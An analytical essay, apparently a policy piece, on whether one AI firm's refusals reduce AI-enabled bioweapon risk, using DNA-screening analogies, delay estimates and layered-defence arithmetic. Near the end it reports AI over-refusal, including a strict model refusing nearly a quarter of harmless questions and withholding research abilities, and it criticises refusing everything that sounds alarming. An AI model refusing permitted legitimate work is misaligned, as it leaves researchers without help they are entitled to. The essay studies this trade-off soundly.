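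The other two claims are compatible, and the evidence for a smaller effect is fairly good. The futility claim mistakenly infers "no effect" from "not sufficient". A town that vaccinates half its children against measles will still have outbreaks, but they will be smaller than they would be without the vaccine. Some things, however, don't work at all until they are complete, such as a bridge. If AI safeguards are more like the bridge than the vaccine, that inference is sound for as long as other firms stay lax.

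### What partial screening does for DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have a similar problem, because some screen their orders and others don't. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, rejects the idea that one company that doesn't screen makes the others' screening useless. It argues that screening also deters people who fear an investigation and gives the police a lead. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in the cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

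But IFP's own modelling is less encouraging for a company that screens when few others do. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, because a determined buyer still has a good chance of finding one that doesn't. Protection improves quickly once the share passes 50 or 60%, and IFP's target is more than 80%. This protection also depends on buyers being unsure which companies screen, so IFP is wary of publishing a list of those that do.

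Strict safeguards have poor coverage across AI models. By a crude count of SecureBio's results, only one developer in ten was strict with all its models. There is also little uncertainty about which models have safeguards, because users can find out whether a model refuses by asking it. LoJack would have deterred far fewer thieves if they could have seen which cars had it.

Users don't know which services read flagged conversations or contact the police, so a few may avoid every hosted model. Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to worry about this monitoring.

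If AI firms are like DNA companies, one more strict firm adds little until most of the others are strict too. That supports calling one firm's safeguards "necessary but not sufficient", since the industry can't reach 80% unless some firms go first. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the strictest AI firm may also have the best model, whereas a given gene works equally well whichever company makes it.

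### How much time a safeguard buys

A strict firm may also have the best model only for a while. Toner points out that the best model costs more to train each year, but matching what an older model could do gets much cheaper. A government can watch the leading models by concentrating on a few enormous data centres, but if it wants to keep a fixed ability out of the wrong hands, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, it has to watch more and more people, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

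Toner concludes that nobody can keep a dangerous AI ability scarce indefinitely. Society instead gets an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with that ability and when bad actors can get one.

One firm's safeguards can provide part of that buffer. If its model gains the ability first, the users it refuses have to wait until permissive models catch up. Estimates of the general lag range from about four to eight months.

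The value of the wait depends on how other people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defences which would remove the danger take 24 months to build. Until they are ready, each month that the ability is freely available adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of an attack.

| Delay | Total risk if work on defences starts when the strict firm's model appears | Total risk if work starts when a permissive model appears |
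|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| 4 months | 5% | 6% |
| 8 months | 4% | 6% |

If governments start preparing before a permissive model is available, an eight-month delay shortens the dangerous period from 24 months to 16 and cuts the total risk by a third, while a four-month delay cuts it by a sixth. If they wait until the model is available, the delay only moves the 24-month period to a later date. A strict firm therefore has to tell people what its model can do, as well as refuse to do it, or nobody will know that it is time to start preparing.

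If the danger levels off once models are capable enough, the firm's safeguards delay it once, by L months. If the danger keeps growing with each new model, the safeguards keep the risk L months behind where it would otherwise be for as long as the firm's lead lasts.

### What defenders can do in four or eight months

Toner, who says she is not an expert in biosecurity, suggests that governments could use the time to tighten checks on people who buy DNA and other key materials, fund vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring.

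Little of this can be done in eight months. IFP expects vaccines and protective equipment to take years to develop and distribute, even if AI speeds up the research. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, and low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Four months might be enough to brief DNA companies on a new danger or order masks. In eight months, a willing DNA company could probably start screening, because free software can already check sequences and, in one study, AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. Passing a law that forces unwilling companies to screen usually takes longer.

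Governments have made little use of the time they have had. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, and more than eight months have passed since then. IFP reported in June 2026 that governments had yet to implement mandatory DNA screening, despite repeated requests from companies that already screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* lists further improvements to screening and says the world is not on track to make them before high-risk models are widely available.

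Cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic gave defenders early access to its Mythos model, but according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare wasting such a head start to China's "zero COVID" policy. China kept the virus out for about two years but vaccinated too few of its elderly people, and a large wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

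The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that a six-month gap between closed and open models could become "a feature" if firms give defenders access to dangerous abilities first. That seems more plausible for software, where defenders can use the same model to write a fix, than for biology, where they may need a vaccine, which takes longer to produce.

### Objections to the argument from delay

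One firm's safeguards can't account for the whole delay of four or eight months. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that once one developer builds a powerful system, a handful of others can often do the same within months, and that without safety mandates their precautions are voluntary. If a lax rival catches up after one month, the strict firm's safeguards have added only one month of delay, however far behind the open-weight models are. The longer delays occur only if all the leading firms keep strict safeguards. They would also end early if someone stole the strict firm's weights or found a reliable way around its safeguards.

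In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that a breakthrough in cheap training could eliminate even that. They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For biology, they propose better screening of orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these defences.

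Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is against governments that license or ban models, and it applies less to a firm that chooses to refuse some questions. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner also wants some delay and doubts only that it can last. She admits that if AI advances very fast, the delay may be too short to prevent a catastrophe. They disagree mainly over how much attention to give restrictions when the harder work lies elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan seem right on that point, because refusing questions for eight months does not add any capacity to make vaccines.

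### RAND's four lines of defence

In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. It focuses mainly on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its nine measures fall under the four lines of defence that Guerra, the lead author, has described. The last column of the table adds a rough judgement of how well each line would work if a permissive model answered an attacker's questions.

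| Line of defence | Number of measures | If a permissive model answers the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Much weaker, though vetted access can still protect the best models and data |
| Keeping materials from the wrong people | 1 | Still works, because the attacker needs the materials anyway |
| Detecting misuse early | 2 | Works in part, because nobody sees a private conversation but companies can share other warning signs |
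| Deterring attacks through early warning, tracing and rapid response | 3 | Still works against anyone who fears retaliation or expects the attack to fail |

Four of the nine measures therefore hardly depend on what any AI model refuses to say. RAND chose this range of measures because controls that stop a lone person may not stop a state programme. The best hope of stopping such a programme is to persuade its leaders that an attack would have too many drawbacks or achieve too little.

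According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND holds that restricting dangerous information "remains necessary" even though determined people with enough resources can get around the restrictions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly says that no single measure is enough, and names AI safeguards and the oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points for intervention.

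However, a strict firm can't count on the other lines of defense being ready. RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Until those measures are in place, preventing misuse may depend more on firms' refusals than anyone would like.

### Multiplying the layers

A simple calculation shows what happens when one layer is weak. An attacker has to get past all four, so if the layers work independently, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one:

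P = information × materials × detection × response

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting the materials, a 50% chance of avoiding detection and a 40% chance of defeating the response. The chance of getting good enough information depends on the AI firms.

| AI firms | Chance of getting the information | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable model is strict | 20% | 1.2% |
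| One firm is strict, and a permissive model is available | 80% | 4.8% |
| No firm is strict | 100% | 6.0% |

The permissive model makes a successful attack four times as likely as if every model were strict, but the layers together still stop more than 95% of attempts. The one strict firm lowers the risk from 6% to 4.8%, because its model is somewhat better than the permissive one and a few people give up. Without that advantage, the information figure would be 100% with or without the firm's safeguards, so the safeguards would achieve nothing in this calculation.

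The strict firm's safeguards reduce risk more when defences elsewhere are poor. If nobody controlled materials, the safeguards would lower the risk from 20% to 16%, a fall of 4 percentage points instead of 1.2. This matters now because DNA screening is still patchy.

Real layers are not independent, so simply multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong answer. One reason is that the same AI help may weaken several layers. In a podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra lists helping people to bypass biosecurity controls as a separate danger from technical help with a weapon. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that physical barriers still matter but are weakening, partly because of suppliers that don't screen and open-source models outside companies' safety systems. Suppose a fully helpful model also raises the chance of getting the materials to 45% and of avoiding detection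 to 70%. With no strict firm, the attack then succeeds 12.6% of the time, more than double the earlier 6%.

A second reason is that someone who gets past one layer is often good at getting past the others. If half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of the four layers, while the other half have a 10% chance, the average for each layer is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a success rate of about 6%, but the true rate is about 33%. Almost all the successes come from the skilled half, who are also the least likely to need a chatbot.

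Anyone estimating the combined effect of several layers of defence should do so separately for each kind of attacker. One AI firm's refusals add very little protection against skilled attackers, and an average across all attackers hides this.

### What refusals cost legitimate researchers

Safeguards also have drawbacks, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. The strictest model in SecureBio's test refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions. Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that Anthropic had kept protein design and other research abilities out of general access on its most capable model. The same week, the firm announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs.

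Ee and Kraprayoon list further drawbacks of restricting access: it delays useful and sometimes life-saving inventions, makes developers' claims about their models harder to check, and divides people into AI haves and have-nots. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already observed that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses as well as harmful ones. They called for more work on reducing the damage an ability does once it has spread.

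COVID-19 has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so an event ten times as deadly would kill about 70 million people. If one firm's safeguards lowered the yearly chance of such an event by 1 in 100,000, they would save an average of 700 lives a year. They would be worth having unless they delayed research that would have saved more lives than that.

The same reduction in the chance of a small attack would save almost no lives. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and lowering the yearly chance of a similar attack by 1 in 100,000 would save, on average, one life every 20,000 years. The case for making scientists put up with refusals therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of a pandemic. That risk is a good reason for firms to refuse a narrow set of questions about the most dangerous agents, but not to refuse everything that sounds alarming.

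Nobody knows whether 1 in 100,000 is about right or a thousand times too high. The figure needs some evidence behind it, because people can justify nearly any restriction by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If the safeguards had no effect, the figure would be zero and no burden on scientists would be acceptable. DNA screening is better supported by evidence. IFP cites an estimate that the UK would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on making it mandatory, and no comparable estimate seems to exist for chatbot refusals.

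Firms can reduce the burden on scientists without giving up much protection. A clearer definition of what is dangerous should stop models from refusing many borderline questions. Guerra told RAND that the aim is "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". She pointed to human genome data, which legitimate researchers can use under controls that protect people's privacy. While a permissive alternative exists, making an already strict model slightly stricter stops hardly anyone, but scientists still bear the full burden of the added restrictions.

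### Where one firm's strictness achieves almost nothing

The futility claim is close to true for some users. A state programme has its own specialists and can run any open-weight model. A trained scientist can get written answers about practical virology from a permissive model and correct some of its mistakes. A stricter model's refusal makes little difference to a determined novice who already has a permissive model running and whose experiments fail because of clumsy technique.

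The firm can still learn something from these users if they ask its model first. Its safeguards achieve almost nothing only if the firm also keeps no useful records or never acts on them, and if the delay the safeguards create has ended or nobody has used it. A firm is in roughly that position if it refuses requests and does nothing more while an equally good permissive model is free to download. The same is true if it guards its newest model carefully but lets an older model that is good enough for the task answer the same questions.

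Few people both want to carry out a biological attack and know how. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, yet such attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". The worry is that AI could give the skills to people who already want to carry out an attack. Refusals most easily stop those who are acting on impulse. But one firm's strict safeguards probably matter most against determined beginners who need a model to do difficult work for them, during the months when only the best models can do it.
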